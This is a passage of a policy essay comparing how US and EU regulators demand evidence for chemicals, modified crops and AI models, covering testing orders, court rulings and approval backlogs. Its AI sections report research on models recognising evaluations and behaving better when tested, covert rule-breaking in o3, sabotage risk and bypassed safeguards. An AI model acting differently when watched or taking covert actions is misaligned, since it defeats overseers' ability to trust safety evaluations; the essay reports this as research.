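An American company with a new chemical sends the EPA a premanufacture notice. The notice describes the chemical, its uses, the expected volume and the likely exposure of workers. The company must attach any test results it already has, but it does not have to run new tests. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. EPA scientists fill the gaps mostly by predicting a chemical's toxicity from that of chemicals with a similar structure.

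Before 2016 the EPA had even less evidence about chemicals already on the market. To require a test, it had to show that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and many people or places were exposed. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary, and then write a separate regulation for each chemical, which usually took years. Denison (2009), in *Ten Essential Elements in TSCA Reform*, calls this a Catch-22, because the EPA needed information about a risk before it could ask for information about the risk. In 32 years the EPA required testing of roughly 200 chemicals, some 60 of them through agreements with manufacturers.

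Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which was campaigning to change the law, but his account of the incentives is hard to fault. If the authorities do nothing until somebody shows harm, a company gains nothing by testing its own chemical and risks giving them a reason to act. The EPA resorted to asking manufacturers of high-volume chemicals to volunteer basic data. *Jumping the Pond* (Sachs, 2009) counted about 2,000 chemicals with new screening data since 1994, but found that detailed toxicity data were still missing for the vast majority. Sachs preferred REACH because it rewards companies for knowing about their products.

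The 2016 amendments let the EPA order a test without writing a regulation when it needs the results to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one. It no longer has to find a risk first. But it must publish a statement explaining why it needs the information, consider alternatives to animal testing, and normally order simpler tests before elaborate ones.

The first court ruling on this power came in July 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024). In March 2022 the EPA had ordered seven companies to test 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a solvent used to make plastics. The Vinyl Institute, a trade association, sued over a required study of how the chemical affects reproduction in birds, and a federal appeals court in Washington annulled the order in *Vinyl Institute v. EPA*.

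Judge Henderson (2024) wrote for a unanimous panel. The court's objection was that the EPA had put much of its reasoning in files that the public could not see, and the agency could not rely on those to justify the order. JD Supra, a legal news site, sets out what was missing from the public record:

- why the agency could not estimate the effect on birds from studies of mammals;
- whether it had considered methods that do not use vertebrates;
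- whether existing information justified skipping the simpler tests;
- how much the test would cost and whether laboratories could do it.

The EPA won on two other points. The judges accepted its choice of an order over a slower regulation, and they held that it could demand the test without first showing that birds were exposed to harmful amounts. The second holding keeps the Catch-22 from coming back. Even the Vinyl Institute's *Legislative Update* acknowledges that the court set a fairly low bar for reissuing the order. The ruling makes each order harder to write, but the EPA can still make a company pay to find out whether its chemical is harmful.

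### Two dossiers for the same maize

A company that wants to sell an insect-resistant maize as food in both markets must give the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) an application whose contents are prescribed by a 2013 regulation. The company describes the inserted DNA and where it landed in the genome. It grows the maize beside a conventional counterpart at eight or more sites, compares the composition of the two, and assesses the new protein for toxicity and allergy. For each single insertion of DNA, it must also feed the whole food to rats for 90 days. The application includes an environmental risk assessment, a monitoring plan and a method for detecting the maize in food. An EU reference laboratory then tests the detection method.

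EFSA's expert panel reviews this evidence and can send questions back until it is satisfied, but it does not normally run experiments. The required 90-day feeding study has been contentious because EFSA's own scientists had not thought it necessary in every case. GRACE, an EU-funded project that fed rats an approved GM maize, concluded that such studies add little when earlier analysis has given no reason for concern, but legislators kept the requirement.

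At the FDA, the company would follow a 1992 policy. It meets the agency's staff, then submits a summary of its safety and nutritional assessment. The summary covers where the genes came from, what the new proteins do, why they are unlikely to be toxic or cause allergies, and how the crop's composition compares with that of its parent. The agency does not prescribe a rat study or normally ask for the raw data. If its scientists are satisfied, they write that they have no further questions and remind the company that it remains legally responsible for the safety of its food. The FDA proposed making notification compulsory in 2001 but never finished the rule. Developers have routinely consulted the agency anyway, partly because grain buyers expect it. The EPA's separate review of the insecticide is compulsory.

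The company pays for the studies in both Europe and the United States, but the rules differ in how much work it must do and how much of that work reviewers see.

### Evidence paid for by the seller

Making the seller pay for the evidence is often the cheapest way to get it, but the seller also chooses the laboratory, designs the study and loses money if the result is bad. Diels and colleagues (2011) reviewed 94 published studies on the health effects or nutritional value of modified crops. Studies with an author employed by industry were much more likely to report results favourable to the product, while industry funding alone made no detectable difference. That pattern could reflect bias, or it could arise because companies mostly publish on crops they have already screened and believe to be safe.

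Fraud has occurred too. In the 1970s American investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a leading contractor for toxicology studies, had fabricated results, and a jury convicted three of its executives in 1983. Regulators responded with Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on record-keeping and inspection that lets an auditor trace a reported number back to the animal it came from. ECHA requested 12 study audits in 2025, 11 of them on studies picked at random. Such audits catch invented data but do little about studies designed to answer the wrong question.

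Publishing a company's safety data lets outsiders check it. In 2005 a German court made Monsanto release its 90-day rat study of MON 863 maize. Séralini and colleagues reanalysed the study in 2007 and reported signs of liver and kidney damage. EFSA rejected the reanalysis as statistically unsound. The dispute continued, but both sides were working from the same data.

Since March 2021 the EU has required companies and laboratories to notify EFSA of studies commissioned to support an application, which makes it harder for a company to hide a study by never mentioning it. EFSA can compare the list with the studies submitted, and a company that cannot explain a gap faces a delay. The same law requires EFSA to publish the studies and allows the Commission to ask it to commission its own in exceptional controversies. The change followed a petition on the weedkiller glyphosate, signed by more than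 a million Europeans, which had asked that public authorities commission the studies instead of industry. The EU did pay for a two-year rat trial of another Monsanto maize, NK603, after Séralini had reported tumours in animals fed on it. The trial, published in 2019, found no harm.

Independent researchers also need access to the product. In 2009, 26 American insect scientists complained to the EPA that seed companies' contracts forbade buyers to do research on the seed. As a result, they wrote, "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". The seed industry later agreed to loosen the terms.

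### What AI developers must write down

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the Code. Every signatory fills in a form on how it built the model, including the sources of its training data and the computation and energy used, and keeps the form for the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body.

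Developers of models with systemic risk must also write a safety framework and, before release, send the AI Office a model report with their test results, safeguards and reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. They must always assess four risks: cyberattack, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The public may get only a summary of the report.

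California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, when it releases a model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks but does not require an outside evaluation. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

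Illinois's SB 315 goes further in checking compliance. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Such an audit resembles an inspection of a laboratory's records. It can establish whether a company did what its framework promised, but not whether the promise was adequate.

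None of these rules contains anything like REACH's list of tests. The Code lists the risks and lets the developer choose the experiments. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, gives an example. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, some using only the internet and others also using the model. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic had designed the trial and decided what score would count as dangerous.

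### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators required one for every offshore oil installation after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why the evidence shows that the installation is safe enough, not just list test results.

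Goemans and colleagues (2024) developed a template for arguing that an AI model does not raise the risk of cyberattacks. The developer first lists the ways in which the model could raise the risk, such as helping a novice break into a power company's network. It then chooses tasks to represent each one, tries hard to get the model to do them, and reports that the model fails. If the tasks are easier than a real attack, failure at the tasks implies failure at the attack. The argument does not hold if the list omits a route to harm or if the testers did not try hard enough. Once a model succeeds at the tasks, the developer must argue instead from safeguards or from the model's good behaviour, which are both harder to establish.

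In October 2025 Anthropic published something close to a safety case, a report arguing that the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work was very low but not negligible. Anthropic chose to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the report. METR agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but few people outside the companies have the skill to find the flaws in such an argument.

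Safety cases can also end up confirming what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case, and an independent adviser had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

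### Tests that depend on the tester

Toxicologists' standard way to avoid missing an effect is to raise the dose. In a 90-day rat study, the highest dose should cause some visible toxicity, but if 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day has no effect, the laboratory can usually stop. Finding no effect at that dose is informative because few people will ever take in as much.

AI evaluators have no equivalent of a highest dose, because they can always try another prompt, tool or round of training. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), by Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, shows how much such choices can matter. Google researchers had reported a 29% success rate on a set of school-level hacking puzzles, and a later team reached 72%. Palisade reached 95% with ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts, without special training. Newer models account for part of the rise.

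Developers can narrow the gap between what their tests find and what attackers could get a model to do. They can test versions of the model without its safety training, or train one to misbehave, as OpenAI did before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it warned that it had worked quickly with simple tools and that more effort would probably raise the scores. The Code of Practice calls for developers to match the effort that realistic attackers could make, but an evaluator may have only weeks to test an open-weight model that attackers can work on for years.

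The other difficulty is that a model can recognise when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that the model said, unprompted, that it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour sometimes increased.

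Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, found a similar effect in 2025. They trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness caused some of the improvement. By February 2026, the problem had deprived Anthropic of a piece of evidence. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw so much of this awareness in preliminary tests that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

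An AI model can learn to recognise a test and behave better during it, which a laboratory rat does not do. The nearest precedent in product regulation is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut their exhaust pollution while the tests ran. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model can pick up the ability in training without anyone intending it.

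Evaluators can look for the problem by reading a model's private reasoning or examining its internal signals, but only the developer can give them access. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR read some of the model's reasoning and relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about how it trained the model. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

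## How sure a regulator must be before it restricts

The law also sets how strong the evidence must be before officials may restrict a product. This standard depends partly on the finding a statute requires, such as "unreasonable risk", and partly on how closely judges check that finding when a company sues. Court review gets less attention than the wording of statutes, but American judges have annulled two of the EPA's broadest chemical bans, both for reasons other than whether the substance was dangerous.

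### Asbestos and the "least burdensome" rule

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest. After ten years of preparation, the EPA issued a ban in July 1989 requiring companies to stop making, importing and selling almost all asbestos products in stages by 1997. The agency estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and prevent 202 deaths, or 148 if it gave less weight to later deaths.

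At the time, TSCA allowed the EPA to restrict a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, but only by the "least burdensome" means that gave adequate protection. Manufacturers sued over the EPA's asbestos ban, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*.

Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, faulted the EPA for comparing a total ban only with doing nothing. TSCA listed milder measures, including warning labels and limits on particular uses. Smith held that the agency had to start with the mildest, weigh its costs and benefits, and move to a harsher one only if the milder one was inadequate. He also found that the EPA had paid too little attention to what would replace asbestos. Drivers might get less effective brakes, and builders might turn to pipe made from vinyl chloride, itself a carcinogen.

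Smith's treatment of the costs raised a dispute that returned 35 years later. By the EPA's figures, the whole ban would cost roughly $2 million to $5 million for each death prevented. Smith considered each product separately, and for asbestos pipe the cost came to between $43 million and $76 million per death prevented. He added that swallowed toothpicks would kill more Americans over 13 years than the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

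The objection about substitutes was fair, but requiring the EPA to rule out every milder option was much more demanding. The agency would have had to estimate the cost of each measure on TSCA's list for each product, and an opponent needed to find only one gap. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this power until 2019.

### What Congress changed in 2016

In 2016 Congress deleted the words "least burdensome" from the Toxic Substances Control Act, so the EPA no longer has to show that it chose the mildest measure. The agency now decides, without regard to cost, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk under its "conditions of use", meaning the ways people use it or foreseeably will. If it does, the EPA must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk. It must consider the costs and benefits of its rule and of at least one alternative.

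Congress did not change the standard of court review. Judges may strike down most federal rules only if they are "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means irrational or unexplained. Under TSCA, courts must also set aside a restriction that lacks "substantial evidence in the rulemaking record", a clause the Fifth Circuit quoted in a 2000 case about toxic waste disposal. The Supreme Court has long defined substantial evidence as what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. How hard this standard is to meet depends greatly on how sceptical the judges are, though it sounds less demanding than the balance of probabilities in a civil trial.

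In March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The chemical industry sued, and so did the steelworkers' union and a coalition of public health groups, both of which thought the rule too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because no challenger had proved standing, the concrete injury a party needs to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that this is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. The judges never considered the EPA's evidence, so the case does not show whether that evidence was strong enough.

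### Europe bans one use of methylene chloride

Methylene chloride, which European law calls dichloromethane, is a cheap solvent that removes paint in minutes. Its vapour is heavier than air and collects in bathtubs and closed rooms. The vapour acts like an anaesthetic, and the body turns some of it into carbon monoxide, so a person stripping paint from a bathtub can pass out and die. Long-term exposure can damage the liver, and the EPA considers the solvent a likely human carcinogen.

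In 2009 the European Parliament and the Council adopted Decision 455/2009, which restricts paint strippers containing 0.1% or more of the solvent dichloromethane. Shops had to stop selling them to consumers and professionals by December 2011, and professionals had to stop using them by June 2012. Industrial sites may still use them if they meet conditions on ventilation, covered tanks, protective equipment and training. A member state may also allow specially trained professionals to use them, as Britain did when it was a member.

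The decision's preamble attributed fatal accidents at work over the previous 18 years mainly to poor ventilation, unsuitable protective equipment and tanks, and long exposure. Better precautions could have prevented many of these deaths, but inspectors cannot supervise householders at home and can hardly keep track of decorators who move from one address to the next. The exceptions therefore covered workplaces that inspectors could visit and people whose training a government could check.

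Europe acted early and firmly on the use of the solvent that was killing people, but placed few restrictions on its other uses. The EU's recommended workplace limit is an average of 100 parts per million over eight hours, four times the American limit, although member states may set stricter ones.

### America tries to ban most of them

*Assessment of Methylene Chloride–Related Fatalities in the United States, 1980-2018* (Hoang et al., 2021) found 85 deaths from the solvent in medical journals and government records, 74 of them at work. Paint stripping accounted for 55% of the workplace deaths before 2000 and 88% after. The true total is probably higher, since a doctor who does not know about the solvent can mistake such a death for a heart attack. People continued to die after the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut its limit from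 500 to 25 parts per million in 1997.

In January 2017 the EPA proposed to ban the solvent methylene chloride in paint strippers for consumers and for most commercial users. The final rule, in March 2019, covered only consumers, though most of the people killed by the solvent were workers. Industry and environmental groups both challenged the rule in *Labor Council v. EPA*, before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The industry argued that the rule would also cut off commercial buyers and that the EPA had not weighed its costs properly, while the environmental groups objected that it did not cover workers. In 2021 the court left the consumer ban in place.

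The EPA meanwhile finished its first full evaluation of the solvent under the 2016 law. In June 2020 it judged 53 uses separately and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). For some of the others, it had assumed that workers wore protective gloves or respirators. The NRDC (2021), an environmental group, argued in court that this assumption was unsupported and had let the agency avoid finding a risk in six workplace uses.

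In 2022, under a new administration, the EPA replaced the separate judgments with a single finding that the chemical as a whole presented an unreasonable risk, and that 52 of its 53 uses contributed to that risk. It also stopped assuming that workers wore protection. The rule it issued on this basis in May 2024 banned 40 uses, including every consumer use, and allowed 13 industrial and commercial uses under strict exposure limits.

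### What the Fifth Circuit found wrong

Two paint companies, East Fork Enterprises and Epic Paint, challenged the rule along with the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued for a stricter one. On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, a unanimous panel struck down the rule and the risk finding behind it, and rejected the Sierra Club's petition. This was the first decision on a restriction that had gone through the 2016 law's evaluation process.

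The panel first objected to the EPA's single risk finding for the whole chemical. Jones (2026) explains in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that the judges read TSCA as requiring a finding for each condition of use, so the EPA must show an unreasonable risk in a particular use before restricting that use. The EPA had argued that the statute refers to whether a "chemical substance" presents a risk. A single finding also has a practical justification, because when a worker degreases metal in the morning and strips paint in the afternoon, both exposures affect the same liver. But a finding about the whole chemical can hide weak evidence on individual uses, much as the average cost of the asbestos ban hid the cost of banning asbestos pipe.

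The second objection concerned protective equipment. The judges found no substantial evidence for the EPA's assumption that workers use none, and said the assumption conflicted with the agency's past practice and with OSHA's standards. In 2022 the agency had reasoned that OSHA's rules don't cover the self-employed and that some employers ignore them. The deaths after 1997 support this reasoning, and they show that a regulator cannot assume every worker has a respirator, though not that no worker has one. The EPA had now been sued both for assuming protection and for not assuming it, and a defensible estimate would probably have to rest on surveys of what workers in each trade actually wear.

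The judges' remaining criticisms were about how the EPA matched its restrictions to the risk. The rule capped average exposure at 2 parts per million over eight hours and 16 over 15 minutes, while OSHA's limits are 25 and 125. The judges doubted that the EPA had justified such low limits. They stressed that it may regulate only "to the extent necessary", and criticised it for moving towards near-zero risk. Congress had removed the duty to choose the least burdensome measure, but the judges' reading partly restores it, because the EPA must again explain why a milder limit would not be enough.

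In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) explains what substantial evidence now requires in the Fifth Circuit. The test is stricter than the ordinary one for federal rules, and the EPA cannot play down information in its own record without a robust justification. The judges also found that the EPA's method of assessing the solvent's risk fell short of the "best available science". The agency therefore cannot simply reissue the rule on the basis of its 47 separate findings from 2020, because a court could ask whether the science behind them has the same faults.

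Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that in May 2025, after another change of administration, the EPA told the court it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions. The judges spent part of the June hearing on policies that the EPA had declined to defend. A group of states, with the New York Attorney General (2025) as lead counsel, had filed a brief supporting the agency that January. The states had a direct interest because federal workplace rules do not cover state and local government employees. The EPA might still have lost if it had defended its whole case, but because it did not, the ruling is weaker evidence of how such a rule would fare with the agency's full support.

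Hitchcock (2026), writing for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, complains that the court made the EPA start again after 12 years of work. The EPA's 2024 prohibitions and exposure limits for methylene chloride no longer apply, so consumer adhesives and degreasers containing it are no longer banned. OSHA's limits still protect most employees, but neither the EPA's limits nor OSHA's protect self-employed contractors. Annulling a rule normally revives the one it replaced, which would keep the 2019 ban on consumer paint strippers in force.

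### Other courts, other wording

Judges can also use the substantial evidence test against a regulator that does too little. DecaBDE is a flame retardant that persists in the environment and builds up in living things. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, found that the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure to decaBDE unregulated. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* (2026) lists these routes as waste disposal and recycling, wastewater, and sewage sludge spread on land. At the parties' request, the existing restrictions stayed in force while the agency reconsidered.

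A small change in a statute's wording can considerably reduce how sure a regulator must be. The American law on cleaning up contaminated sites lets the EPA list a substance that "may present substantial danger". In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the listing of PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, under this clause. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the judges required a serious and real risk, but not certainty. TSCA itself requires less certainty for new chemicals, since the EPA can impose a protective order just because it has too little information.

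### How European courts review precaution

The leading European case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Danish scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council withdrew the drug's authorisation anyway in 1998, and the manufacturer, Pfizer, sued.

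In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed. The judges held that officials may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or demand zero risk. Officials need a scientific assessment as thorough as circumstances allow, but not proof that the danger is real, as under the Commission's 2000 Communication on the precautionary principle. They may depart from their own scientific advisers if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight. On complex technical questions, the court checks for manifest error and does not substitute its own view for theirs.

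The methylene chloride rule would have had a better chance under this test. European judges could have let the regulator choose a cautious assumption about gloves, provided it had considered the evidence, but they would still have examined how it weighed the consequences. In May 2018 the General Court upheld EU limits on three neonicotinoid insecticides, which harm bees, but annulled the main limits on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed what those limits would cost.

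A European regulator can also lose in court because of a scientific mistake. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled. The scientific committee had used the wrong particle density to calculate how much dust had overloaded the lungs of rats. The Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2025. EU judges examine the scientific evidence, but they usually overrule a regulator's assessment of it only when they find a specific and serious error.

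Apart from any difference in judges' attitudes, the EU's legislators enacted its methylene chloride ban, whereas an agency issued the American ban as a rule. American courts do not require a rulemaking record from Congress, which wrote a ban on manufacturing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial oils, directly into TSCA.

### What an AI regulator would have to show

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article does not set this condition for withdrawal, the harshest measure, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", as every request must be. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of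 its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A test result and a plausible route to harm should be enough to meet the standard in *Pfizer*. If the Commission found that a model helps novices plan the release of a pathogen, its concern would be more than conjecture, even though it would not know how many people might try. The Commission would also have to address the provider's contrary evidence and consider the costs, as it failed to do with fipronil. Before withdrawing a model, it would be wise to meet the "serious and substantiated" test as well, because the EU's principle of proportionality requires stronger grounds for harsher measures.

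Judges as strict as those in *East Fork* would ask which use of the model creates the risk. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model the way the EPA listed 53 uses of a solvent. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can block requests about pathogens and allow the rest, so a regulator that banned the whole model would have to explain why blocking was not enough. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can enforce such a limit. The same test result could therefore justify stopping the release of an open-weight model but not withdrawing a closed one.

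A regulator that restricted an AI model solely on tests run with its safeguards removed would be assuming that no safeguard works, as the EPA assumed that no worker wore gloves or other protection. It would need evidence of how often safeguards fail, and some exists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The effort needed was rising, though. Experts took about 10 minutes to get around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

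The likelihood of harm would be even harder to establish. The EPA lost on methylene chloride even though it had a count of deaths and decades of animal studies. For a biological attack planned with an AI model, a regulator would have to estimate how many people want to carry one out and how many would succeed with the model's help. A law that made officials prove an "unreasonable risk" would require something like that estimate. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed such a risk, although it left enforcement to lawsuits by the state's attorney general.

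All three proposals before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but whether a block survived in court would depend heavily on what the law required officials to show. If they had to show that a model "presents" an unreasonable risk, they would be in the same position as the EPA in *East Fork*. If the bill said "may present", as the clean-up law does, they could act on a serious danger they could not yet measure. Senator Schiff's approval requirement would put officials in the strongest position if the developer had to prove safety, because they could refuse approval by pointing to gaps in its evidence. They would still have to give reasons, and since 2024 American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

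A court as strict as the one in *East Fork* would probably uphold an order to strengthen a particular safeguard if the regulator had shown that the safeguard failed. It would probably also uphold a demand for more tests, judging by how the court in *Vinyl Institute* read the EPA's power to order them. It would probably strike down an order withdrawing a closed model because of a dangerous ability if the regulator had no evidence about the model's safeguards.

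## Who decides, and how long it takes

Where a company needs approval before it can sell a product, an unanswered application keeps the product off the market just as a refusal would. But officials don't have to give reasons for the delay, and judges have little to strike down because they review decisions. Few of the products that waited longest in Europe and America were ever formally refused.

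### How the EU approves a modified crop

A company sends its application to the authorities of one member state, which pass it to EFSA for a scientific opinion. EFSA aims to give this within six months, but that period pauses whenever it asks for more data, and the opinion often takes years. The European Commission then has three months to draft a decision, which it puts to a committee of officials from the member states.

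The committee can approve or reject the draft only by a qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant at least 55% of the states (15 of today's 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Suppose governments representing 45% of the population vote yes, 35% vote no and 20% abstain. Neither side has 65%, so the committee gives no opinion. The Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee, where the same governments vote under the same rule. If they deadlock again, the Commission may adopt the decision alone.

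Legislators meant this last step for rare cases. In 2015 the Commission acknowledged that it had become the norm, because the member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against approving a modified food or feed. Abstaining suits a government whose voters dislike modified crops but whose farmers want them, because the Commission then takes the blame.

The European Commission has authorised dozens of modified maize, soybean and other varieties for import as food and animal feed, partly because European livestock farmers depend on imported soya. It has been far more reluctant to allow modified crops to be grown in Europe.

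### Amflora, maize 1507 and MON 810

BASF sold the Amflora potato for its starch, which suits paper and glue. Its developer applied for approval in Sweden in 1996. EFSA published a favourable opinion in early 2006, but the member states deadlocked in committee that December and again in the Council in July 2007. The potato carried an antibiotic-resistance gene, which its makers had used to identify the modified cells. The Commission consulted its scientists again about that gene instead of deciding, and BASF sued it in 2008 for failing to act. The Commission approved the potato in March 2010, more than 13 years after the application.

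Farmers planted a few hundred hectares of Amflora potatoes. In January 2012 BASF stopped selling them and announced that it was moving its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. In December 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the approval because the Commission had never put its revised draft to the member states after obtaining a new scientific opinion in 2009.

In 2001 Pioneer and Dow applied to have maize 1507, which makes a protein that kills a pest called the European corn borer, grown in Europe. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In September 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act on the application. At a Council meeting in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed approval, five supported it and four abstained. Germany's abstention left the opponents short of a qualified majority. The states deadlocked again in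 2017, and the Commission has never approved the maize for planting.

Monsanto's MON 810 maize makes a similar protein against the same moth. The EU approved it in 1998, and it is the only modified crop that European farmers still grow, mostly in Spain, on about 46,000 hectares in 2023. Monsanto applied to renew the approval in 2007. EFSA supported renewal in 2009, the member states deadlocked in 2017, and the Commission has not decided on this application either. But EU law extends an expiring approval until there is a decision on renewal, so the same indecision that has kept the other maize out of European fields lets farmers keep planting MON 810.

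### The standstill and the World Trade Organization

From October 1998 to May 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops, even for import, although no law required it to stop. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had new rules on labelling and tracing, and the Commission stopped pressing the applications through.

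The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's delays in approving genetically modified crops. A WTO panel reported in September 2006 that the EU had operated a moratorium in practice between June 1999 and August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay", which the WTO's agreement on food safety and plant health forbids. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products it examined. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. Under this reading of trade law, a government may keep a product off the market while it decides, but it must decide without undue delay.

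Approvals for import resumed in 2004, but approvals for planting barely did. In 2015 the EU tried to break the deadlock with Directive 2015/412, which lets a member state ban planting of an EU-approved crop on its territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy. By that October, 17 countries and four regions had opted out. The Commission had hoped that governments with this power would stop blocking approvals for the whole EU. But votes deadlocked again in 2017, and the directive had given governments another way to refuse crops without leading to any new approvals for planting.

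### American crop reviews

In the United States, APHIS alone decides whether to release a modified plant from its rules, with no vote by the states. It is supposed to answer petitions within 180 days. In the 1990s it took about six months on average, but by 2011 the average had passed three years. One cause was a series of lawsuits over weedkiller-tolerant alfalfa and sugar beet, in which judges ordered full environmental impact statements. APHIS then reorganised its reviews and set a target of 13 to 16 months.

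Smart, Blum and Wesseler's *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States and the European Union* (2017) puts the average approval time between 1998 and 2015 at 2,467 days in the United States and 1,763 in the EU. The American system was slower than its reputation, but these averages don't show that the EU was faster, because the American count includes years of field trials and nearly all the European approvals were for import. The two systems differed more in how many crops they approved for planting. APHIS has granted more than a hundred petitions, while the EU has approved only one new crop for planting since 1998, the Amflora potato.

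### The EPA's 90 days

The EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical and can extend the review to 180. Before 2016 it dropped about 80% of new chemicals from review and let them go on sale, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. In 2016 Congress required a risk finding on every new chemical, which multiplied the agency's workload by about five, without extending the 90-day deadline.

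The EPA has rarely met its deadlines for reviewing new chemicals. It completed 1,163 reviews between 2017 and 2022, fewer than 10% of them on time, and from 53% to 90% took 181 days or more, according to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, counted 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 were past 90 days and 307 had waited more than a year. The EPA completed 216 notices in the 2024 fiscal year, so the queue is about two years' work at that rate. A wider count in Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), which includes applications for exemptions, fell only from 584 to 571 between January and June.

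The EPA rarely refused chemicals outright. Of the 2,267 notices it closed between June 2016 and April 2025, it allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with them. It barred 23, or held them back until the company produced more data, and a court annulled nine of those orders. Companies withdrew 466 notices, about one in five. Some presumably withdrew for commercial reasons, but others must have foreseen the EPA's terms or grown tired of waiting.

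### Whose fault is the backlog?

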